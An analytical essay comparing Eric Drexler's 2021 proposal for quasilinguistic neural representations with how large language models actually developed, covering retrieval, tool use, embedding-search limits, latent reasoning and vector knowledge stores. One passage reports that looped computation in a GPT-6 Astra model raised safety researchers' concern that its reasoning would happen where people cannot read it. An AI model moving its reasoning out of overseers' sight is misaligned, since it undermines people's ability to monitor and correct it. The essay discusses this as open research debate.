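# Eric Drexler's 2021 QNR report and how its expectations compare with large language models

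## What the report proposed and what it predicted

Quasilinguistic neural representations (QNRs) are a proposed medium in which AI systems would store, exchange and reason over knowledge. The medium replaces words with embeddings, the lists of numbers neural networks use to represent meaning, and grammar with graphs that link those embeddings. K. Eric Drexler proposed it in *QNRs* (2021), a 175-page report written at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at the University of Oxford. Two much shorter texts by Drexler accompany the report. *Language for Intelligent Machines* is a two-page prospectus from September 2021, and *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research* is a post from early 2022 that contains most of the forecasts.

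Drexler first became known for his work on nanotechnology. In the 1980s, as Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology's spring* recounts, he proposed a route to it that starts from the molecular machinery of living cells and makes it more machinelike. He later turned to AI, and his 2019 report on "comprehensive AI services" described advanced AI as a wide range of separate services rather than a single agent.

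When the QNR report appeared, the best-known large language model (LLM) was OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020. An LLM is a neural network that learns to predict and produce text by training on very large amounts of it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and had learned from about 300 billion words. ChatGPT came out more than a year after the report. *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, an essay from the period, credits models of this kind with "the first inklings of a more general form of artificial intelligence".

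Drexler granted that language models wrote fluent, fact-rich text, but argued that their outputs "neither build nor communicate reliable knowledge". They had memorised telephone numbers and the first 824 digits of pi, but they made many errors, and their developers had no easy way to correct them. He thought they lacked literacy in the full sense, which meant being able to read, assess what they had read, and write down things worth keeping so that later readers could build on them.

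### Embeddings, graphs and the definition of a QNR

An embedding represents a word, an image or some other item as a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. A neural network learns these numbers in training, and items with similar meanings end up close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two lists when they are treated as arrows. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the items are unrelated.

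Embeddings suit neural networks because networks learn through very small adjustments. A training program measures the error in an output, works out how much each number contributed to it, and adjusts that number slightly. It can move an embedding a little way from "cat" towards "tiger", but it can't change a word by a small amount. This is what Drexler meant when he faulted natural language for its "nondifferentiable vocabularies" in the abstract of *QNRs*.

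He also faulted it for "impoverished syntax", which graphs are meant to address. A graph is a set of items (nodes) joined by links (edges), which may carry labels or vectors. Grammar already gives each sentence a tree, a restricted kind of graph in which words form phrases and phrases form clauses. In a general graph, links can also run between distant sentences, and every mention of the same person can lead to one shared node, so readers don't have to work out whom a pronoun like "she" refers to.

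A QNR is a graph whose nodes carry embeddings and which works somewhat like a sentence or text. Drexler's 2022 post calls QNRs "vector-attributed graphs with quasilinguistic semantics" and adds that training would shape them, whereas human designers shaped the symbolic databases of older AI. His examples are far from language. One is a grid of faces, each represented by a point in a space of face embeddings. Each face differs slightly from its neighbours in ways that would be hard to describe in words. Another is a map of which proteins interact in a yeast cell, with an embedding for each protein.

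### An illustration: merging two sentences

The example that follows is an illustration, not Drexler's own, and its similarity figures are hypothetical.

The graph for the sentence "The nurse gave the boy a vaccine" has four nodes. One stands for the act of giving, and three edges labeled "giver", "recipient" and "thing given" lead from it to nodes for the nurse, the boy and the vaccine. The graph for a sentence from another document, "On Monday a health worker gave a child an injection", has the same shape, plus a fifth node for Monday.

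Older reasoning programs combine statements by unification, which lines up two structures and fills blanks in one with the corresponding parts of the other. Such a program can match "*someone* gave the boy a vaccine" to the first sentence and conclude that *someone* is the nurse, but it cannot match the two sentences above because "nurse" and "health worker" are different symbols. Soft unification matches and merges two structures if their parts are similar enough in meaning. With a similarity threshold of 0.7, for example, every pair in the table matches.

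| Role | First graph | Second graph | Similarity | Merged graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | giving | giving | 1.00 | giving |
| Giver | nurse | health worker | 0.81 | nurse |
| Recipient | boy | child | 0.86 | boy |
| Thing given | vaccine | injection | 0.77 | vaccine, by injection |
| Time | (none) | Monday | (none) | Monday |

The merged graph contains more information than either sentence. Where one description is narrower, the merge keeps it, so "nurse" replaces "health worker" and "boy" replaces "child". "Vaccine" and "injection" each add something, so the new embedding combines them. Monday carries over because nothing contradicts it. In his 2022 post, Drexler describes replacing equality with similarity, and the blanks of classical logic with "refinable values with partial constraints". "Child" is such a value because it limits who the recipient may be and can be refined to "boy".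 The prospectus term for such orderings from general to specific is "soft semantic lattices". A merge seeks the most general description that satisfies both inputs.

Two sentences with similar meanings may describe different events. The two clinics, for example, may have treated different boys. A system that merged the sentences would then add a falsehood to its store, so it would need evidence about sources and context as well as a similarity score.

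Before Drexler's report, Cingillioglu and Russo had proposed a form of soft unification in *Learning Invariants through Soft Unification*. Their neural networks learn from examples alone which parts of a pattern act as variables, as "someone" and "somewhere" do in "if someone went somewhere then they are there". Drexler proposed making operations of this kind work across very large bodies of knowledge.

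### From text to QNR and back

Drexler proposed that networks learn to produce these graphs by converting natural language to QNR and back, so nobody would write them by hand. One network takes in a passage and produces a graph of embeddings. A second network gets only the graph and must reproduce the passage or translate it into another language. The training program then compares this output with the correct text and passes the error back through both networks. The second network cannot recover anything the first leaves out of the graph, so over many passages the graphs should come to hold the meaning. This training requires every stage to be differentiable. Embeddings trivially are, and Drexler noted that graph representations can be made so.

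Drexler also suggested training a network to fill in hidden parts of a graph. Language models of the time already learned by guessing hidden words, and he hoped that guessing hidden parts of a graph would teach a network to draw inferences about ideas rather than wording.

Once trained, such networks could translate existing writing into QNRs in bulk. For a sense of scale, Drexler noted that Google's translation service processed more than 30 trillion words a year, about a hundred times the number in GPT-3's training data.

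### The argument that QNRs can express more than language

The prospectus makes its central claim in a few lines:

1. What a language can express depends on its components and on the structures that combine them. In natural language these are words and syntax. In QNRs they are embeddings and graphs.
2. Embeddings can stand for any word, and for more besides.
3. Directed graphs can represent any syntax, and more besides.
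4. QNRs can therefore be "strictly more expressive than natural language".

The claim about words is easy to accept, since one can assign a vector to each word in the dictionary and have nearly all of the space left over. Drexler's *LLMs and Beyond* (2025) states that a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical size for a modern language model, has room for more than 10²⁰ vectors of which no two have a cosine similarity above 0.15. A large English dictionary has well under a million entries.

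The cosine similarity of two random directions in a space of N dimensions has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√N. For 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. A similarity of 0.15 is more than nine standard deviations from zero, and the chance of one that high is below one in 10²⁰. One can therefore keep adding random vectors, discarding any that land too close to an earlier one, until there are about 10²⁰ of them.

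The claim about syntax is just as safe, because a tree is one kind of graph. The argument holds, but its conclusion is modest, since text can also represent any vector by spelling it out digit by digit. QNRs are more compact than text and easier to compute with, but room for 10²⁰ distinct vectors does not mean that a network will learn 10²⁰ useful meanings. Drexler himself treated the claim that QNRs can "in practice, strongly outperform natural languages" as a stronger one that needed the wider discussion in the full report.

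Two questions remain open. The first is whether networks can learn such a medium at all, and in a form that other networks can use. A commenter on the 2022 post observed that neither the post nor the prospectus deals with drift, the gradual change of meaning in both human languages and neural representations. Peter McCluskey, reviewing the full report in *QNR Prospects* (2022), wrote that the scheme seems to need some standardisation of the space of meanings, but could not judge how large an obstacle that was. The second question is whether a new medium would improve on text by enough to justify the work of building it. Text already exists in enormous quantities, people can read it, and every language model can use it.

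### A definition with soft edges

Several readers could not say exactly what a QNR was. One commented under the 2022 post to ask for a brief mathematical definition, not seeing how Drexler had defined a syntax over embeddings that really generalised logic and language. Another, who had read parts of the report as well as the post and McCluskey's review, wrote of the report's core idea that "I can't crisply define it". McCluskey had replied to an earlier question from this second reader by suggesting that Drexler intends much looser rules of composition than linguists use for syntax trees, and conceded that there was no clear answer to this kind of confusion.

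Drexler wrote in a footnote to the prospectus that nothing clearly separates QNRs from the vector and graph representations of the day, and that "arguably, QNRs are already in use". He took this as a sign that the proposal was realistic. That is reasonable for an engineering proposal, but it is a problem for a forecast. Drexler also remarked that the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, in effect operates on a fully connected graph, and the items in that graph are vectors. If that is enough to make a QNR, then the prediction that future systems will use QNRs had come true before he made it, and no later event could refute it.

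Drexler's 2022 post used a narrower term, "QNR-enabled system", for a system that relies on QNRs as a main way to organise, accumulate and apply knowledge. This term gives a fairer test. A lasting store of linked embeddings that machines add to and work from would qualify, but vectors that a model computes while answering a question and then discards would not, because they don't accumulate knowledge.

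### Five expectations

Drexler's short texts contain five expectations that later events can bear on, and he worded some of them much more firmly than others.

1. Detailed knowledge will move out of the model and into external stores. Drexler (2022) called it "implausible" that training a trillion-parameter model is the best way to record facts such as the 824th digit of pi. He wrote that "we can expect to see a growing range of systems" that look up most of their knowledge and keep skills and common sense in the network. This is the firmest of the five, and the safest, since researchers had been publishing such retrieval systems since 2020.
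2. The medium of that knowledge will be vectors and graphs. The 2022 post opens with the statement that future systems "will likely use" QNRs, and later finds it likely that QNR-enabled capabilities will be widespread. By the conclusion this has softened to "likely will (or readily could)".
3. Machines will write lasting contributions to shared knowledge. The 2021 prospectus has the word "must" here, but as a condition: machines must do this if they are to match competent humans. On whether QNR-based systems will in fact refine and extend knowledge at the scale of the internet, the word is "could".
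4. QNR-based systems will complement or replace foundation models, the large models, GPT-3 among them, that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks. The wording is "could potentially complement or replace", which hedges twice. The "or" makes it weaker still, since almost any useful addition complements a model.
5. Such systems will be easier to inspect, correct and align with human intentions. Drexler (2022) wrote that QNRs "could be opaque" but that their structure "should tend to" make them relatively interpretable, and that editing a store of separate items "may be practical".

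The first two are forecasts of what is likely. The other three are mostly claims about what could happen, and such a claim isn't wrong just because the thing hasn't happened yet. None of the five has a date or a probability.

Expectations of this kind can receive one of four verdicts. An expectation is *met* if systems in wide use by December 2026 do what Drexler described, in roughly the medium he described. It is *met in another form* if they do it by other means, such as plain text. It is *not met* if neither has happened, though an expectation with no deadline may still come true. It is *too vague to judge* if no possible outcome since 2021 would have counted against it.

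In *QNR Prospects*, a review of the report, McCluskey drew from it the sharper prediction that simply scaling up GPT-3 would not produce human-level generality "with a plausible amount of compute", possibly because each new version relearns the basics from scratch. With QNRs, new services would build on stored knowledge. McCluskey thought the existing ideas might bring AI services close to human level in about a decade, and likened the advance to programmers replacing tangled jumps in their code with reusable subroutines. McCluskey also warned of several times the usual number of mistakes in the review, and was unsure whether Drexler had new ideas or had compiled ones that many researchers were about to reach anyway.

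McCluskey, not Drexler, made the prediction about scale, and it is hard to judge whether it was right. GPT-3's successors are far more capable, but their developers did more than scale it up. Drexler (2025) lists reinforcement learning and training for reasoning among the additions, and says that models trained this way are no longer really "language models". Their progress is still evidence against any view that AI needed a store of QNRs to advance this far.

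### Drexler's record as a forecaster

Readers disagree about how far to trust Drexler on the future. In a 1993 prediction archived by Elon University, he said that around 2015 devices would shrink to molecular size and a million supercomputers of the day would fit in a pocket, which did not happen. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, introduced a retrospective on the dates that Drexler and six other technological optimists gave in 1995 for advances such as indefinite lifespans. A critic who cites that retrospective says that Drexler came last of the seven, having expected molecular assemblers, revived cryonics patients and uploaded minds by 2026. Defenders answer that in 1986 he foresaw a global hypertext system within a decade, when hardly anyone else did. They add that his strength is showing what is possible, and that he now rarely predicts when anything will arrive.

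His record on AI is shorter and bears more directly on QNRs. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 post about his 2019 report on AI services, notes that foundation models are missing but excuses this because the report came out two months before GPT-2. The post credits Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems where others had imagined one. A commenter disputed this, arguing that the millions are identical copies of a few models and that the field had produced "three big labs with three big foundation models" instead of a market of modular services. The same commenter gave Drexler significant credit for having long forecast a technological singularity in 2026, a date his critics hold against him.

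Drexler's poor timing on nanotechnology is weak evidence about the QNR texts, because they give no dates. His 2019 report is a closer precedent. In it he expected developers to divide capabilities among many specialised services, but they put those capabilities into a few large general models. In the QNR report he expected developers to separate knowledge from the model that uses it.

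## Knowledge kept outside the model: retrieval, search and tools

Drexler's firmest expectation was that AI systems would look up detailed knowledge in external stores, while the network kept skills and common sense. He thought it hopeless to train a single stand-alone language model to a professional standard in all of number theory, organic chemistry and the academic controversies over the Tang dynasty.

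The argument has three premises:

- Rare facts are expensive to keep in a network's parameters, and they come out unreliably.
- Searching a very large store is cheap. Drexler pointed to Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, which recommends products by similarity search at the scale of a billion items, in a space of 160 dimensions.
- Facts can be separated from skills, so a network that holds fewer facts can still read and reason well.

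The separation of facts from skills matters most, because even efficient search doesn't help a model that can't use what it finds.

### How retrieval-augmented generation works

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the simplest way to give a language model an external store. Suppose a steam railway wants a chatbot to answer visitors' questions from its handbook. (The example and its similarity figures are hypothetical.)

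1. A program cuts the handbook into short passages. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and the program stores the two together.
2. A visitor asks, "Can my dog come on the train?" The same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
3. Similarity search compares this vector with the stored ones. "Pets travel in the rear carriage" scores 0.74, "Trains leave at 11.00 and 14.00" scores 0.52, and "The café closes at 16.00" scores 0.11.
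4. The program pastes the best two passages into the prompt, which is the text the language model reads, and adds the question after them.
5. The model answers that the dog can come, in the rear carriage.

The passage about pets ranks first although it shares no important word with the question. A keyword search would have ranked the timetable higher because it mentions trains. The language model's parameters stay the same, so if the railway bans dogs next year, its staff need only change one passage.

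### RETRO, the evidence Drexler had

Drexler's best evidence was RETRO, a DeepMind language model with retrieval built into the network. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) had described it about a month before he wrote.

RETRO handles text in chunks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). After each chunk, it computes an embedding of that chunk and searches a store of 28 billion chunks for the nearest neighbours. Each neighbour comes with the 64 tokens that followed it in its original document, because they are a good hint about how the current text should continue. A small second network encodes these passages, and the main network draws on them to predict the next chunk, without the retrieved text being added to the prompt. It does this through an extra component called chunked cross-attention, which appears in every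 third layer from the sixth on.

RETRO's full store held about 1.75 trillion tokens, and its index was 93 terabytes. A lookup took 10 milliseconds, and RETRO needs only one per chunk of text. Search time grows with the logarithm of the store's size, so doubling the store barely slows a lookup.

RETRO, with 7.5 billion parameters, predicted text from a large and varied collection called the Pile about as well as GPT-3, which has some 25 times as many parameters. This measure favours a model that can find a near-copy of the passage it is predicting. Borgeaud and colleagues found that RETRO exploited such overlaps more than ordinary models did, though copying did not account for all of its gain.

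Question answering is closer to what Drexler had in mind, and RETRO's results on it were good but less striking. On Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, RETRO scored 45.5%, compared with 30.4% for a model of about the same size without retrieval. A rival system, FiD, reached 51.4% by feeding retrieved passages and the question into an existing language model.

### Why retrieved text went into the prompt

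Researchers still study RETRO's design. The experiments in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency* (2025) use it, including its 64-token chunks. But the railway chatbot's method of putting retrieved passages in the prompt is the one that spread. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), Singh, Yu and colleagues measured what retrieval adds to models of different sizes by putting five passages before each question.

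Convenience probably explains most of this. RETRO's method needs extra layers and further training, although Borgeaud and colleagues could add both to a finished model using only 3% as much text as its original training. Pasting passages into a prompt needs neither, and it works even with a model that users can reach only through a company's website. Prompts also became much longer. RETRO worked on 2,048 tokens at a time, enough for 16 of its 128-token passages and nothing else. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released in 2026, accepts up to 1 million tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*

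### Models that choose their own tools

In the basic form of RAG, a program searches once, before the model starts, whether or not the question calls for it. With tool use, the model decides whether to search. Developers train the model to write requests in a fixed format, such as a search query or a few lines of code. A program outside the model carries out each request and adds the result to the text the model is reading. The model then continues, and may search again with better words, open a page or run a calculation on what it found. OpenAI's Deep Research writes reports this way, alternating between reasoning and internet search. Drexler's 2025 essay *Large Knowledge Models* cites it as a good illustration of how outside information reduces reliance on a model's "faulty, opaque, and too-creative" memory.

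Coding agents also use files as tools. An agent opens the files it needs to change, and it may keep notes in a text file so that it can resume the work in a later session. The model both reads and writes this external store, which consists of ordinary sentences.

The footnotes of Drexler's 2022 post include examples of models using search and other tools. One describes LaMDA, a Google dialogue system that used snippets from something resembling Google Search. Another cites a network that solved mathematics problems by writing programs to compute the answers. Other models wrote their own search queries. By 2021, BlenderBot 2.0 had learned to do this from human conversations paired with searches. Borgeaud and colleagues thought that relying on this kind of training data would limit how far the method could scale.

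In the systems that developers later built, one general language model directs all these tools by writing requests as text, and it receives the results as text. The post does not describe this arrangement. Drexler did mention program-writing, but as a sign that language models and QNR-based systems might fit together.

### The claim to have anticipated systems of many parts

Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* looks back over two years of his writing. In it he says that "compound, multi-component AI systems have become dominant" and that his framework "anticipated this direction".

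A language model with a search engine, a code interpreter and a folder of notes is a system of several parts. Claude Fable 5 can also run subagents in parallel, each working on a piece of a larger task.

Drexler's claim to have anticipated this trend seems only partly right. A footnote to the essay quotes Berkeley AI Research describing the same trend in February 2024, around the time his series began, so the series was not early. His 2019 report was early, but it described systems made of specialised services, not copies of a few general models. Today even products with different names can share a network. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

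The essay also states that "this work is not an exercise in prediction". *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic reading, makes the same point: Drexler describes the range of systems that people could build and does not make straight predictions about which ones they will. That is a reasonable subject, but if one of those systems is built, he deserves less credit than if he had forecast it.

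### Accuracy with and without lookup

Retrieved text can make small models less accurate. In one experiment from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters answered 19.5% of 200 questions correctly from memory, but only 12.0% when it also had retrieved passages to read. Telling it to ignore unhelpful passages raised the score to just 12.5%. A model with 8 billion parameters also did worse with every retrieval method tested. Having any extra text to read hurt models of up to 3 billion parameters. Passages chosen because they held the answer spoiled about as many previously correct answers as poorly matched ones did.

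Facts and skills may be hard to separate neatly. Reading a passage and picking out the right information is a skill that seems to need a fairly large network, and a network of that size can also store a great many facts.

Singh and colleagues found a similar but less discouraging pattern. They trained models of 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens and paired them with retrieval stores of various sizes. Retrieval raised the probability of the correct answer more for the smaller models. On most of the multiple-choice tests, however, accuracy rose more for larger models with more training, because accuracy depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

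Most of the benefit came from quite small stores. A store with one token per parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain Singh and colleagues observed. For a model with 3 billion parameters, that store would be a little smaller than Wikipedia. RETRO kept improving with stores of up to 1.75 trillion tokens, but that was on text prediction, where a bigger store is more likely to contain a near-copy of the text being predicted.

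Singh and colleagues also filled the store with text the model had already seen in training. This gave 72–92% of the gain that new text gave. The result is good evidence for Drexler's view that networks record facts unreliably, since the models had been trained on the text once and still did better when they could retrieve it.

Much larger models can use what they find, but how much this helps depends on the task. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search, page fetching and code execution, a gain of about 200 questions. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if they confirmed that the model had retrieved it from such a source. A modest gain is to be expected, because the exam tests reasoning as well as knowledge,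 and its makers avoided questions that a quick search would answer.

Tools help much more when the model has to work through a document to find the answer. On GDP.pdf, a test of 100 real-world prompts about PDF files, Claude Fable 5 passed 29.8% unaided and 87.6% when it could run Python code, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### What similarity search can miss

Search over billions of items takes as little computation as Drexler supposed, but it does not always find the right ones. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on any search that uses a single vector per document.

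Suppose a store holds n documents, and a user might want any k of them. For every such set there must be a query vector that scores its k documents above all the others by some margin, which Weller and colleagues write as 2γ. It follows that the query vectors for any two sets lie at least 2γ apart, and a space of d dimensions has room for only so many vectors with that spacing. Therefore

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

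where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k documents.

With γ = 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard in practice, a retrieval system needs embeddings with at least 17 dimensions to be able to return any 2 documents out of a billion, which is easily achieved. To be able to return any 1,000, it needs at least 6,177 dimensions, but the largest embeddings used in research have around 4,096. An embedding space can therefore have room for 10²⁰ distinct meanings and still have too few dimensions for a search to return every combination of documents.

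Weller and colleagues built LIMIT to test real systems. It contains 50,000 short descriptions of invented people and the things they like, with 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?" Each question has two correct answers, both from the same group of 46 people. This group forms 1,035 possible pairs, so the questions cover nearly every pair.

Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right people into their first 100 results, although the task looks trivial. Training one of them on similar questions hardly helped. Keyword search got a nearly perfect score. The researchers then tested a version with only the 46 people, replacing the liked things with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". The keyword score fell by more than 89%, and one embedding model's score fell by 39%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, answered all 1,000 questions correctly when given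 them together with the 46 original descriptions.

The theorem explains only part of this failure. Weller and colleagues found that 12 dimensions are enough for the 46-person version if the vectors are fitted directly to the answers, yet the models that failed it had at least 1,024. Today's embedding models therefore fall well short of what is geometrically possible. LIMIT is also harder than ordinary use by design, since users don't normally ask for every possible pair. But it suggests that a knowledge store needs a capable model to read what it retrieves. Search engines already use embeddings to make a shortlist and a slower, more accurate model to sort it, and a model with tools can try several searches and read the results.

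### Knowledge in the weights kept growing

If detailed knowledge were moving into external stores, developers could build models that know less. Drexler did not claim this in his 2022 post, where he noted that weights and stores can hold overlapping content, but his argument suggests it. The leading models have instead come to know more.

Artificial Analysis (2026), an AI testing company, runs a factual knowledge test called AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong guesses. Claude Fable 5 scored 40, 7 points above the previous leader. The Decoder, a news site, attributes the lead mainly to more correct answers rather than fewer false ones. It adds that accuracy on this test closely follows size among models with public weights, which hints that Fable 5 is larger than any model Anthropic had previously released to the public.

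The same test supports Drexler's complaint about reliability. Fable 5 had a hallucination rate of 55%, meaning that when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined to answer.

Facts stayed in the model partly because of how developers train it. A language model learns skills and facts from the same text by the same method, predicting what comes next. Singh and colleagues point out that standard training puts all the available data into the weights. They suggest dividing the data so that the model absorbs some and looks up the rest.

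Training a model with access to an external store does not seem to be enough to keep knowledge out of its weights. RETRO predicted text only a little worse than an ordinary model of its size when its store was switched off, so its weights had apparently learned most of what they would have learned without the store. Knowledge in the weights also helps with searching, because choosing a good query or noticing that a page is wrong takes some knowledge of the subject.

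Drexler treats the separation of knowledge from the model as still to come. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that emerging advances "promise to break the link between model size and knowledge scope". He is referring to stores that hold vectors instead of text.

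## Vectors and graphs against text as the medium of knowledge

Drexler's most distinctive expectation was that machines would store knowledge, reason with it and pass it on as embeddings linked in graphs. The external stores that language models came to rely on, such as web pages, company documents and an agent's own notes, hold ordinary text instead.

### Vectors that vanish and vectors that last

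A language model turns each token of its input into a vector, a list of numbers often several thousand long, and each layer of the network updates each vector using information from the others. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that some of this activity amounts to reasoning that never appears in the output. But the vectors normally exist only while the model is working on a particular text, and other systems don't read them.

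Drexler proposed a lasting store that many systems would share. In a footnote to *LLMs and Beyond*, he writes that "embedding" usually means a persistent representation and not "a transient neural activation", but the essay's main argument is less careful about this distinction. It uses the fact that language models process vectors to forecast that knowledge stores will hold them. That fact is well established, but it is weak evidence for the forecast, because people still store knowledge in books even though their brains don't hold it as printed words.

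Vector databases, which many RAG systems use, come closer to the proposal because their embeddings persist, but the embeddings work as an index. In the railway chatbot, the program uses the vector for "Pets travel in the rear carriage" only to find that sentence, which the language model then reads. Drexler wanted the model to read the vectors themselves, so the spread of vector databases confirms only part of his forecast.

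### The case against text

In his 2025 essays, Drexler argues that a model has to work out the meaning of a passage again each time it reads it, often without its original context, and that putting an idea into words loses some of it. *Large Knowledge Models* calls this loss "semantic quantization noise". Quantization means rounding to the nearest permitted value, as when a thermometer shows only whole degrees. A writer whose meaning falls between two words has to choose one of them, and a reader who summarises the text rounds the meaning again.

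Text is a much narrower channel than vectors. A vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits, while choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most 17 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of vectors, because much of that space may hold nothing useful and a writer can always use more words. The loss is also smaller within a single session, because a model can still use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens. The loss matters most when one model writes text for another to read.

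*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of latent-space research, adds that reasoning in text is slow. A model's written reasoning on a hard problem can run to thousands of tokens, most of which serve grammar and continuity. The model has to produce them one at a time, with a full pass through the network for each.

### The case for text

Text has the advantage that so much of it already exists, but Drexler's plan to translate it in bulk into QNRs is a fair answer. He estimates that this would cost roughly as much as training a large language model.

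Compatibility is a harder objection to answer. Any language model can read text, but it can use stored vectors only if its developers have given it a way to take them in. Vectors also depend on the network that produced them. If the owner of a vector store switches to a better embedding model, the old vectors no longer match the new ones, and the simplest remedy is to process the original text again, so the owner has a good reason to keep it.

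Text also records details exactly, such as every digit of a telephone number, whereas a vector that represents the number's general meaning may not preserve them. People can read text, so they can find and correct mistakes without special tools.

### Reasoning without words

Language models do better on hard problems when they write out intermediate steps, a method known as chain of thought. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) tests a wordless version called Coconut. Normally, a model's last layer produces a vector, the model uses it to pick a token, and that token becomes the next input. Coconut skips the token and uses the vector itself as the next input.

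The researchers started with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and trained it on problems with written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vectors, later the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning was left. One test, GSM8k, consists of grade-school math problems. In another, ProsQA, the model must find a path through a web of statements about invented categories such as "lempus" and "grimpus".

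| What the model used to reason | GSM8k | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Vectors (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Identical "pause" markers, with the same gradual training | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, with the same gradual training | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Nothing, with training on answers alone | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Hao and colleagues argue that a vector can keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. In one ProsQA problem, after the first vector, the model's most probable category had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model assigned 0.87 to a category on a different branch.

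The table suggests that most of the gain on ProsQA came from gradually removing the written steps. Models trained with pause markers, which are the same for every problem, did almost as well as Coconut. On GSM8k, the vectors did 10 percentage points better than the markers. Written reasoning was still better, but Coconut used about a third as many tokens.

Coconut also depended on text to learn. When Hao and colleagues skipped the gradual training and had the model develop its own vectors from questions and answers, it scored 14.4% on GSM8k, lower than the model with no reasoning. Later research continued to use small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies Coconut in three models, the largest with 4 billion parameters.

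Meta's Large Concept Models, which Drexler cites in *Large Knowledge Models*, are another attempt to avoid using words as the medium. They work on sentence embeddings and predict a whole sentence at a time.

The closest equivalent in a leading model is recurrent depth, or looping. An ordinary Transformer sends its vectors through a stack of layers once before producing a token, while a looped one sends them through some of the layers several times. For example, a model with 60 layers that runs 20 of them twice does 80 layers' worth of computation for each token. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* disclosed that OpenAI had used such a technique in GPT-6 Astra. Safety researchers worried that the model would do more of its reasoning where people couldn't read it.

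OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible (Kahn 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, infers that Astra must still write down much of its reasoning. Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, questions whether looping has anything to do with hiding reasoning.

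A model that reasoned entirely in vectors would still not be the system Drexler described unless it stored those vectors for later use. Astra is evidence that computation in vectors is valuable, but every earlier language model had already made that clear.

### Storing facts as vectors

Wang, Isazawa and colleagues (2024), in *KBLaM*, built a store much closer to Drexler's proposal. It begins with facts in three parts: a name, a property and a value. For a fact such as "the purpose of the north signal box is to control the level crossing" (an invented example), the procedure is as follows:

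1. An embedding model turns the name and property, "the purpose of the north signal box", into a vector called the key.
2. It turns the value, "to control the level crossing", into another vector.
3. Two small trained adapters convert these vectors into the form that the language model's layers use.
4. When a question comes in, the language model compares it with every key and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.

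The language model never receives the facts as text, which saves a great deal of computation. Suppose a store has 1,000 facts of 20 tokens each, and a question has 20 tokens. If the facts are in the prompt, each layer compares all 20,020 tokens with one another, or about 400 million comparisons. With M facts and a question of N tokens, KBLaM needs (M + N) × N comparisons per layer, or 20,400 here.

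Wang and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 more than 10,000 facts in this way. On invented facts like those in its training, it answered about as well as the same model with the facts in its prompt. They could compare the two only up to 200 facts, because the prompt version ran out of memory. On facts from the emails of Enron, a failed energy company, KBLaM did worse, though still better than a model with no access to the facts. Changing a fact means replacing its pair of vectors, without retraining the model.

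KBLaM's store also has a weakness we would expect from the case for text: Wang and colleagues warn that compressing a value into a fixed-length vector makes it unreliable for exact names and numbers. The store is small compared with the 28 billion chunks of text that RETRO searched. KBLaM compares each question with every stored fact, so the computation grows with each fact added, and a store on Drexler's scale would need a search step first.

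*Memorilla* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that can read whole documents. The system represents each chunk of a document as one embedding. For each question, a trained network with 194 million parameters processes all the embeddings and condenses what seems relevant into 16 vectors. An unmodified language model with 8 billion parameters then reads these vectors, followed by the question in words.

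Memorilla scored 84.33% on FactKG, a test of judging whether claims are true. The same language model scored 80.43% when given all the source text, which took 108 times as many tokens. Memorilla also had the best average over eight tests, but it scored 59% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions with only four short abstracts to read, where several simpler methods scored 67%.

Differences in training help to explain the surprising result that a summary in 16 vectors beat the full text. Fallahpour and colleagues trained the memory network on practice questions from the same eight tests, while the model reading the full text had no such practice. Some of the gain may therefore come from familiarity with the tests. Models of this size also handle long texts poorly, so the advantage might shrink or disappear with a leading model.

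On questions about stories, Memorilla did better than RAG on those beginning with "how" or "why" and worse on those beginning with "who" or "which". The vectors seem to capture the gist of a story but lose the names.

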